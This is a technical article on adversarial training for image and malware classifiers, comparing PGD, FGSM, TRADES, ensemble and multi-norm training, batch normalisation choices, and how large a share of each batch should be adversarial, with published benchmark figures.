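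Training on only one of several equally bad perturbations can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations have losses 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b, where a and b are the changes to two of the model's weights. At the current weights, both losses are 1. The attack returns the first perturbation, whose gradient is (1, 2). A step of size 0.1 against this gradient sets a to −0.1 and b to −0.2, which lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second to 1.3. A smaller step also raises the worst-case loss, which is 1 + 3s for any step size s. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of size 0.1 against it lowers both losses to 0.9.

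Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, generalises this averaging. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method takes several adversarial examples, computes the weight gradient for each, and looks for the best weighted combination. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

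Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but near-ties may be common. Mądry and colleagues found that the local maxima around a single image had nearly equal loss but lay in nearly unrelated directions, so many other perturbations are almost as bad as the one the model trains on. The update is harmful only if the weight gradients of these perturbations conflict, which the experiment didn't measure.

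PGD also stops at local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argued that each local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies there. The update therefore lowers the loss for that adversarial example, but this guarantees nothing about other perturbations within the budget.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that repeated updates will converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat training as a game in which the attacker and the model take turns, each giving its best response to the other's last move. They proved that this can fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although a stable and robust solution exists. Real training takes small steps instead of jumping to the best response, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that the difficulty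 doesn't come only from deep networks.

The case for PGD training is therefore mostly empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes the point about Danskin's theorem, but observes that adversarial training still seems to work in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### What more attack steps buy

Replacing plain FGSM gives the largest gain, but this gain is small at small perturbation budgets, and the remedies for catastrophic overfitting reduce it to a few points at 8/255.

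Gains from adding attack steps appear to level off quickly. In the runs that Mądry and colleagues plotted, the loss reached by the attack rose steeply and flattened after a small number of steps. Testing their PGD-7 model with 20 steps instead of seven lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, and changing the other attack settings lowered it little further. So a seven-step attack misses some perturbations that a longer one finds, but this test doesn't measure how much robustness a model would gain by training on the longer attack.

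Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. This is slightly less than the number of passes through the network would suggest, probably because the attack steps take less computation, since they need gradients for the image but not for the weights.

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, argued against very strong training attacks. They attacked an undefended Inception v3 by repeatedly stepping towards the least likely class. The attack succeeded on 74.1% of images after one round, 96.8% after two and 98.1% after three. By the third round, some images looked visibly different, and they worried that training on such images would make the model worse. Their evidence for this is weak. The visible differences suggest that the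 perturbations grew with each round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of larger perturbations. PGD avoids this problem by projecting the perturbation back within a fixed size limit after each step.

There is evidence that training on a strong attack requires a large network. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks could learn the digits from clean images, but gave the same answer for every image when trained on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reduced the clean accuracy of their smaller network from 92.7% to 79.4%, and that of a version with layers ten times as wide from 95.2% to 87.3%. The wide network was also slightly more robust, with 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 compared with 43.7%.

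### What a larger training budget costs

A model has to make the same prediction for every perturbation within the budget, so a larger budget leaves fewer features it can rely on. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, the clean accuracy of models trained with N-FGSM was 26 percentage points lower at a budget of 16/255 than at 4/255.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with that of ordinary models. For some of them, a figure was available for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 4.0 points less accurate at an L2 budget of 0.5, which is a weaker threat. The dataset affects the loss at least as much as the threat does. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the average loss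 at 8/255 was 14.0 points. On ImageNet it was 8.5 points at half that budget. On MNIST, the robust model of Mądry and colleagues lost only about 0.4 points at a budget of 0.3, because handwritten digits are nearly black and white and remain recognizable after large changes.

These averages combine models published years apart. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The averages also depend on comparing robust models with similar ordinary ones. Bunzel reports that the leading L2 model on CIFAR-10 slightly exceeds its ordinary counterpart, but he had no published figure for an ordinary model with that architecture, so he used a much smaller network for the comparison.

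Training at a given perturbation budget also protects against attacks with smaller budgets. When Mądry and colleagues tested their models at budgets below the training value, accuracy was the same or better. Accuracy fell at larger budgets, and on MNIST it dropped sharply just past 0.3. A developer who is unsure what attackers can do therefore has a reason to err towards a larger budget, although this lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

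An attacker who can change each pixel by half of its full range can turn every image a uniform grey, which no model could classify. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to dismiss an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.7.

Even a perturbation budget of 8/255 may be slightly too large on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that fooled their best model under AutoAttack. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original label, and that human accuracy would level off near 90%. A model that trains on such images learns to give answers that people would consider wrong. The estimate also means that 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target at this budget.

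### Current results on standard benchmarks

Robust accuracy on the standard benchmarks has hardly changed since 2024. Bunzel wrote in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The table shows the leading entry for each benchmark, with accuracy in percent. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, and the last column shows its average over all the models that RobustBench lists.

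| Benchmark and budget | Leading model's architecture | Clean | Robust | Average robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 53.44 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 76.36 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 32.12 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 | 46.69 |

All four use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training so that attackers have fewer variations to exploit. It only helps models that have already been adversarially trained.

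Papers disagree about which CIFAR-10 model leads under the L-infinity norm. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first, while *Auto-ART* (2026) treats a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues, at 70.69%, as the state of the art. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the leader in the table has the same architecture as the model of Bartoldson and colleagues and is probably that model with MeanSparse added. They reported 74% without MeanSparse, so it would account for a little over a point. Because MeanSparse changes the network's features to make attacks harder, I would want to see that gain hold up against attacks adapted to it before relying on it.

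These results came from training on an ordinary attack. Bartoldson and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues' recipe and trained on PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, using the TRADES loss, which balances clean and robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model, which has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, used the same budget and step size but seven steps instead of ten. The attack can't explain much of the 30-point difference between the two models' accuracies. The newer recipe's far larger network, averaged weights and 300 million synthetic training images are much more plausible causes.

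Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% no matter how much compute goes into training, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take an impractical amount of compute.

### Training on examples from other models

PGD keeps the model from weakening its own training attack by improving the search for adversarial examples. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2017, does so by generating some of the examples on other models. They train several ordinary networks in advance and freeze them. For each batch, they pick one of these networks or the current model, run a one-step attack on it, and train the current model on the result. The current model can still distort its own loss surface to make FGSM fail, but this doesn't weaken the attacks generated on the frozen networks.

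Experiments by Mądry and colleagues show the problem clearly. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three wide CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. Some attacks ran on the network under test. Others ran on a separately trained network of the same design, and the resulting images were then shown to the network under test.

| Network under test | FGSM on itself | FGSM on an ordinary network | PGD-7 on itself | PGD-7 on an ordinary network | PGD-7 on a PGD-trained network |
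|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.7 | 21.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| FGSM-trained | 95.1 | 53.7 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 71.6 |
| PGD-trained | 56.1 | 85.6 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 64.2 |

The FGSM-trained network looks almost immune to FGSM images made on itself, but it misclassifies nearly half of those made on an ordinary network. Ensemble adversarial training adds images made on other networks to the training data, so the model is also trained to classify them correctly.

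The method does little against an attacker who has access to the model's gradients. The FGSM-trained network correctly classifies over half of the PGD images made on an ordinary network but none of those made on itself, which shows how much this access can matter. The table includes no ensemble-trained network, but Mądry and colleagues report that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for those too. In terms of the min-max objective, an image that fools a frozen network may be far from the worst perturbation for the network being trained.

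The choice of the other networks also matters. PGD images from an ordinary network lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 1.3 points, while those from another PGD-trained network lowered it by 23 points. Training on images from an ensemble of ordinary networks would probably do little to improve a model that is already fairly robust.

### Training on several norms

Different norms allow very different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the table shows how three budgets allow them to change on the 0–255 scale.

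| Budget | Largest change to a single value | Change if spread evenly over all values |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| L2, 0.5 | 128 | 2.3 |
| L1, 10 | 255 | 0.8 |

None of these budgets allows every change that another allows. For example, the L2 attack can change one value 16 times as much as the L-infinity attack can, but it can't change every value by 8.

A linear classifier shows why a model can be robust under one norm but not another. An L-infinity attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An L2 attack lowers it by ε times the weights' L2 norm, and an L1 attack by ε times the largest absolute weight. Suppose an input has one strong feature with value 1 and 100 weak features with value 0.2 each. One classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and all the others 0. A second gives each weak feature a weight of 0.05 and the strong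 feature 0. A third averages the two sets of weights. All three score the clean input at 1, and an attack succeeds if it makes the score negative.

| Classifier | Score under L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | Score under L2, ε = 0.8 | Score under L1, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong feature | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 100 weak features | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Half of each | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

L-infinity training favours the strong feature because many small weights add up, while L1 training favours the weak features because no single one has much effect. Only a classifier that balances the two kinds of feature resists all three attacks, and its margins under L-infinity and L1 are much smaller than those of the classifiers that specialise in each.

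To find such a compromise, a developer can train on all the norms together. One way is to average the losses from a separate attack for each norm p, with its own budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Another is to run the same three attacks but train only on the one that does the most damage:

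$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

For the compromise classifier above, the worst-attack rule would train only on the L-infinity example, since it has the lowest score. Averaging would also train on the L2 and L1 examples, which the classifier already handles better. The worst-attack rule more closely matches the goal of resisting every attack, but it is more sensitive to the budgets. If one norm's budget is so large that its attack is always the worst, the rule never trains on the other norms.

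*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes combining the norms inside a single attack, called multi steepest descent. At each step, the attack computes the gradient once and derives three candidate moves from it:

1. For L-infinity, it moves every value by the same amount, following the sign of the gradient.
2. For L2, it moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.
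3. For L1, it moves only the values with the largest gradients.

At each step, the attack generates one candidate for each of three norms, projects each candidate back into its norm's budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The attack can therefore begin with a few large changes and switch to many small ones if that works better. Running three complete attacks separately and comparing the results can miss such a path.

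The methods also differ in how much computation they need. With ten steps per attack, averaging and the worst-attack rule both need 30 gradient computations per image. Averaging then trains on three adversarial examples instead of one. Multi steepest descent needs ten gradient computations, plus 30 forward passes, which take less computation, to compare the candidates.

### How far robustness carries over to unseen attacks

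Robustness from PGD training carries over well to other attacks with the same norm and budget. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model using a different loss function, proposed by Carlini and Wagner, and measured 46.8% accuracy, about the same as under PGD-20. On MNIST, none of the other attacks they tried lowered accuracy more than PGD with many restarts. AutoAttack lowered their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only slightly more than PGD-20 did, although training included none of AutoAttack's four attacks.

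Robustness to attacks under one norm carries over only partly to attacks under another, and a developer shouldn't count on it. For example, the first layer of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, using only three of its 32 filters. This works very well against L-infinity attacks, which can't brighten a dark pixel enough to cross the threshold, but an attack that can turn a few dark pixels white can cross it.

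Mądry and colleagues reported quite good accuracy under L2 attacks, even at a budget of 4.5, where the changes could confuse a person. But they used PGD, which relies on gradients, and a dark pixel below the threshold passes no gradient back through the thresholding layer. PGD may therefore have missed changes that would have fooled the model, so the result could overstate the model's robustness.

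*Auto-ART* reports a similar concern for newer models. It tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the L-infinity leaderboard under L2 and L1 attacks as well, and concludes that testing several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing only one misses. The leaderboard positions in the earlier table are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks under other norms. Bunzel adds that they may not predict how well a model performs on corrupted images or on data unlike its training set.

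The usual norms may not make sense outside image classification. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, studied classifiers that detect malicious Android apps from features that are either present or absent. Any edit to such a feature has an L-infinity size of 1, so they counted edits instead. Against an undefended model, an attack that adds the most influential feature at each step evaded detection 32.8% of the time, and an iterated version of FGSM did so 15.0% of the time. Another gradient-based attack had a rate of 5.6%, the same as the share of malware that the model missed without any attack. Training on examples from that last attack would have done almost nothing to prepare the model for the other two.

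## What share of each batch should be adversarial

After choosing an attack, a developer decides how many examples in each batch to alter with it and how much weight to give those examples in the training loss. People often confuse these two quantities. Doubling the number of altered examples roughly doubles the computation needed to run the attack, while doubling their weight in the loss requires no extra computation.

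### Number and weight

Kurakin and colleagues wrote a loss that controls the two separately:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i\in\text{adv}} L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\right)$$

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" used batches of 32 images (m = 32), 16 of them adversarial (k = 16), and gave each adversarial image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one in the loss (λ = 0.3). The 16 clean images therefore carry 16 units of weight and the 16 adversarial images carry 16 × 0.3 = 4.8, or about 23% of the total. Copying the even split but leaving λ at 1 would raise the adversarial share of the weight to 50%.

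A developer can also use fewer adversarial images and give each one more weight. With k = 4 and λ = 7, four adversarial images carry as much weight as 28 clean ones. This avoids most of the computation needed for the attack, but the update probably becomes noisier because half of it depends on four images. When the whole batch is adversarial, λ cancels out.

Kurakin and colleagues varied k on ImageNet, training and testing on adversarial examples made with a single step towards the least likely class. The table shows accuracy in percent, with test budgets on the 0–255 scale. The weight column is calculated on the assumption that they kept λ at 0.3.

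| k (of 32) | Share of batch | Share of weight | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 78.2 | 31.5 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 4% | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 25% | 9% | 78.1 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 50% | 23% | 77.6 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 75% | 47% | 77.1 | 73.0 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 76.3 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

Four adversarial images per batch gave 86% of the improvement that 16 gave at ε = 8, with no loss of clean accuracy. Going from 16 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and brought no measurable improvement. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is about ±0.4 points, so the last three scores at ε = 8 are effectively tied.

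The small share trailed k = 16 most at large budgets, by 9.6 points at ε = 16 compared with 2.1 at ε = 2. This may be because Kurakin and colleagues chose training budgets at random and most were small, so a model trained on few adversarial images got very few large perturbations.

These results provide little evidence about resistance to stronger attacks, since Kurakin and colleagues' models still failed against an attack that took repeated steps. A small share of adversarial examples may be enough to teach a model to resist a single-step attack but far too small to teach it to resist PGD.

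### Equal mixing and fully adversarial batches

Goodfellow and colleagues' equal mixture uses both versions of every image:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y)$$

Kurakin and colleagues' loss gives the same balance as equal mixing when k = 16 and λ = 1, but equal mixing takes more computation because it attacks every image. With PGD-10 and 32 original images, replacing half of them takes about 192 pairs of forward and backward passes per update. Equal mixing takes about 384, slightly more than the 352 of a fully adversarial batch. Equal mixing is a way to protect clean accuracy, but saving computation requires attacking fewer images.

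Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples, which lowers accuracy on clean images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes an attempt to recover that accuracy with batches that were half clean and half adversarial. Clean accuracy rose slightly, but robust accuracy usually fell by a roughly proportional amount.

The paper attributes this to features that help on average but are easy for an attacker to reverse. Training on clean images leads the model to rely on those features, and an attacker can take away whatever accuracy they add. If this explanation is right, changing the share of adversarial examples only trades accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack.

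Results from a method that trains on several budgets are less clear. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) uses clean inputs with probability M/(M + N) and otherwise picks one of N perturbation budgets at random. With four budgets, raising M from 1 to 2 would raise the clean share from 20% to 33%. On CIFAR-10, raising M from 1 to 2 had the following effects, in percent.

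| Network | M | Clean | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.08 | 66.69 | 43.45 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 92.77 | 66.83 | 44.85 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 94.19 | 69.40 | 48.27 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 94.56 | 68.87 | 46.63 |

More clean training improved clean accuracy in both networks. At 8/255, it made the smaller network 1.4 points more robust and the larger one 1.6 points less robust. Differences this small could come from chance variation between runs, so they don't show that the best share depends on network size.

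### TRADES

TRADES keeps the full loss on clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's output. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that robust error has two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across. TRADES has a term for each:

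$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\right]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the penalty in this form. Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ, so a larger λ puts less emphasis on robustness in their paper but more in Kurakin and colleagues'.

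β sets the price of changing a prediction under attack. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack. Its clean loss is 0.105 and its divergence is 0.311. A more cautious model gives 0.75 and 0.65, for a clean loss of 0.288 and a divergence of 0.025. At β = 0.5 the first model has the lower total loss, 0.26 against 0.30. At β = 1 the cautious model does, 0.31 against 0.42. The two are level at a β of about 0.64.

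The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it is zero for a model that gives the same answer to everything. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line from 0 to 1, where the correct class switches at intervals of ε. A classifier that gets every interval right has no natural error, but an attack can always move an input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β approaches zero and towards the second as β grows without limit.

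The attack also differs from ordinary PGD by maximising the divergence instead of the loss on the correct label. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the clean image, so its gradient is also zero and an attack starting there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from the clean image plus a small amount of random noise.

They measured the effect of β with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and testing with PGD-20. The last column shows how many points of robust accuracy the model gained for each point of clean accuracy it lost, compared with the previous row.

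| β | Clean | Robust | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.3 |

Up to β = 2, robust accuracy rises by at least two points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Past β = 3, it rises by less than one point, and the gains are close to the variation between runs. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, a much smaller loss for each point gained.

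Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with other methods on larger networks. Their version of Kurakin and colleagues' method adds the loss on adversarial examples, measured against the correct label, to the clean loss. The table shows the two parts of each model's robust error under PGD-20, in percent.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
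| Fully adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30 | 47.04 | 12.70 | 40.26 |
| Clean loss plus adversarial loss | 85.25 | 45.89 | 14.75 | 39.36 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 | 11.36 | 39.50 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 15.08 | 28.31 |

Compared with fully adversarial training, TRADES at β = 6 cut boundary error by 12 points and raised natural error by 2.4 points. TRADES's lead at β = 1 is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Mądry and colleagues' method, its clean accuracy was 85.49%, so implementation details alone can shift these figures by nearly two points. A 1,000-step PGD attack lowered the β = 6 model's accuracy only to 56.43%, though adding PGD steps is a weaker check than using a different kind of attack.

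TRADES attacks every image, so the adversarial share is 100% at every β. Lowering β improves clean accuracy but saves no computation.

### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch, then applies a learned scale and offset. During training, the layer also keeps running averages of the means and standard deviations for use at test time.

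Mixing clean and adversarial images changes the mean and standard deviation used in batch normalisation, so later layers receive different values for the same image depending on the adversarial share. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In a clean batch, the average clean image has a normalised value of 0. In a batch that is half adversarial, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the average clean image has a normalised value of −0.71 and the average adversarial image +0.71. If 20% of the batch is adversarial, these values are −0.31 and +1.25.

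In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found that adding clean images to adversarial training weakened robustness in their experiments. They argued that this happened because clean and adversarial images come from different domains, and one set of batch statistics describes the mixture badly. Their remedy gives each normalisation layer two parallel branches, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. They also tried normalisation layers that don't use batch statistics.

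*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) uses the same idea, but its goal in adding adversarial examples to training is to improve a model's performance on ordinary images. Its method uses an extra branch for each additional kind of input, so training on clean, distorted and adversarial images would require two extra branches.

The evidence that clean and adversarial images produce different statistics is weaker than it first appears. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compares two ImageNet models, one trained only on clean images and one only on adversarial images, and finds very different means and variances in the fifteenth layer. But the two models have different weights, which could produce different statistics even on identical images. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that correcting a flaw in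 Xie and Yuille's comparison makes the gap smaller than they claimed.

The remedy may work because the two branches have separate scales and offsets, rather than because they have separate statistics. In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (2022), models that used the same batch statistics for clean and adversarial images but separate scales and offsets reached high clean and robust accuracy, similar to models with two full branches. Separate scales and offsets also worked with layers that normalise each image on its own and so use no batch statistics. These results fit the alternative view in *Towards Understanding Dual BN*, which treats clean and adversarial images as two tasks instead of two domains. On this view, the model benefits from having some parameters for each task, and mixed statistics are a smaller problem.

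A model with two branches has to use one of them at test time, and a deployed system usually can't tell whether an input has been attacked. An evaluation that uses the clean branch for clean inputs and the adversarial branch for attacked ones therefore gives a pair of scores that no single deployed model achieves. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) criticizes both earlier methods for this. Its own method uses the clean branch only during training and sends every test input through the adversarial branch.

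*Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) trains one model that takes the balance between accuracy and robustness as an additional input, with separate normalisation for clean and adversarial features. The operator can adjust the balance after training, without training a new model for each setting.

Developers who keep a single branch should probably follow Kurakin and colleagues' advice to put clean and adversarial images in the same batch. Alternating between fully clean and fully adversarial batches would make the statistics jump at every update.

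### Medical imaging

Developers of medical systems have used several of these methods but have published little evidence about what share of each batch should be adversarial. *Advancing Diagnostic Performance and Clinical Usability of Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* applies separate normalisation to chest X-rays. *On the Role of Deep Learning Model Complexity in Adversarial Robustness* compares adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by more than 60 points on chest X-rays, 73 on skin images and 46 on retinal scans, at a different budget for each, and lowered clean accuracy on all three. The comparison doesn't show whether a smaller share would have kept more clean accuracy.

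*RobMedNAS*, which concerns networks that generate medical images, makes the share random. For each source image S and target image T, it uses the loss

$$b\,L(S, T) + (1-b)\,L(S_{\text{adv}}, T), \qquad b \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$$

so b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The paper calls p the probability of replacement, but in the formula b = 1 keeps the clean image. Anyone reusing the method should check which way round the code has it, since a mistake would turn a share of 20% into 80%.

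A random share also varies from batch to batch. *RobMedNAS* uses batches of six in its ordinary training, and at p = 0.5 about one such batch in 32 would be entirely clean or entirely adversarial. This variation would disturb the batch statistics in a network with batch normalisation, even if the average share were right.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* varies the number of rounds of adversarial retraining, using universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. After five rounds, the rate at which the attack changed predictions fell from 70.2% to 13.1% on retinal scans and from 81.7% to 46.7% on chest X-rays, with little improvement on skin images. The X-ray result is less encouraging than it looks because the retrained model put most attacked images in the same class. More adversarial training evidently doesn't help every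 dataset equally, but this experiment can't separate the effect of the adversarial share from that of repeated retraining.

### Too many adversarial examples in malware detection

Podschwadt and Takabi write that adding more than 100 adversarial examples during training left a malware detector more vulnerable. They attribute this finding to Grosse, Papernot and colleagues' *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), but the original experiment supports a narrower claim.

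Grosse and colleagues trained classifiers on Android apps with batches that were 30%, 40% or 50% malware. They then made 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples by adding features to malicious apps, mixed them with harmless apps, and trained each network for one more epoch on the resulting batch. Finally, they attacked each network again and measured how much of the malware it had detected could now get past it.

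For the 30% network, training on 100 adversarial examples lowered this rate from 73% to 67%. Training on 250 raised it, to as much as 79% for the 30% and 40% networks. The 50% network, by contrast, improved only with 250 examples, and only from 69% to 68%.

So the claim holds for two of the three networks, and the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 adversarial examples, since Grosse and colleagues tested no values in between. They also appear to have varied the number of adversarial examples without varying their share. They mixed the examples with harmless apps at each network's original malware ratio, so at a ratio of 30%, 100 adversarial examples would go with about 233 harmless apps, and 250 with about 583.

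The baseline is uncertain too. Earlier in the paper, Grosse and colleagues report a rate of 63% for a network with the same design and malware ratio as the one that started at 73%. If the difference comes from separate training runs, chance variation is larger than the effects they measured. Compared with the 63% baseline, even the network retrained on 100 examples was slightly worse than before retraining.

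Podschwadt and Takabi's experiment suggests that heavy use of adversarial examples needn't backfire. They trained on the min-max objective and generated the examples with an iterated version of FGSM. On a small set of 398 apps, training cut the evasion rate from 100% to 7.8% for the attack used in training and to 27.5% for Grosse and colleagues' attack. The model also missed less unaltered malware, 2.7% compared with 11.7% before. An attack that removes telltale features still succeeded every time.

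The results may differ because Grosse and colleagues trained on a fixed set of examples made against the original network, while the min-max objective calls for new ones as the model changes. They did recommend repeating the process with new examples.

### When a smaller share is enough

The best share depends partly on how often attacks will occur. Suppose a fraction q of inputs after deployment are attacked and all errors are equally harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, TRADES with β = 1 makes fewer errors than β = 0.1 once q passes 19%, and β = 5 makes fewer than β = 1 only once q passes 47%. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, these thresholds fall to about 2% and 8%. This assumes that attackers don't respond to the choice of β, which is optimistic because attackers target weak models more.

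A small share also makes sense when the goal is better generalisation. Kurakin and colleagues recommended adversarial training for models that overfit, even where security isn't a concern, because it acts as a regulariser. Their ImageNet models were not overfitting, and adversarial training slightly lowered their accuracy on clean images.

Attacking only 20% of a batch with PGD-10 reduces computation from eleven pairs of passes per image to about three. Asante and colleagues' result with a chosen 20% suggests that the loss of robustness can be small if the developer picks the right images, but they tested robustness only against PGD. For images picked at random, evidence from multi-step attacks suggests a trade-off of lower robustness for better clean accuracy, and developers can't predict its size from any published ratio. In 2024, *Practical Considerations for Adversarial Training*, by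 Sengphanith, Marez and Parameswaran, still listed the ratio as an open question for practical use, along with whether it depends on the model's complexity.

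## When attacks start and how often they are recomputed

Developers can vary their use of adversarial examples over the course of training as well as within a batch. They can start with clean images and add attacks later, strengthen the attacks gradually, or reuse old perturbations instead of computing new ones. All three save computation. Stopping training early also saves computation and often improves robustness.

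### Starting the attacks late

Kurakin and colleagues tried training on clean images alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 of about 150,000 steps. The delay changed final clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The longer delays lowered accuracy on adversarial examples with large perturbations by up to 4 points. A delay of 10,000 steps made no statistically significant difference, and they adopted it because it let them start many experiments from the same partly trained model.

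They attacked half of each batch with a single step, which added roughly 50% to the computation per update. Even the longest delay would therefore have reduced total computation by only about 9%.

Delaying the start of attacks is much more valuable when the attacks take multiple steps. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 155 epochs. They then attacked test images using the weights from earlier epochs and tested the final model on them. It classified images made with the earliest weights almost as well as clean ones. The images became much more damaging when made with weights from around epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped and the weights began to settle.

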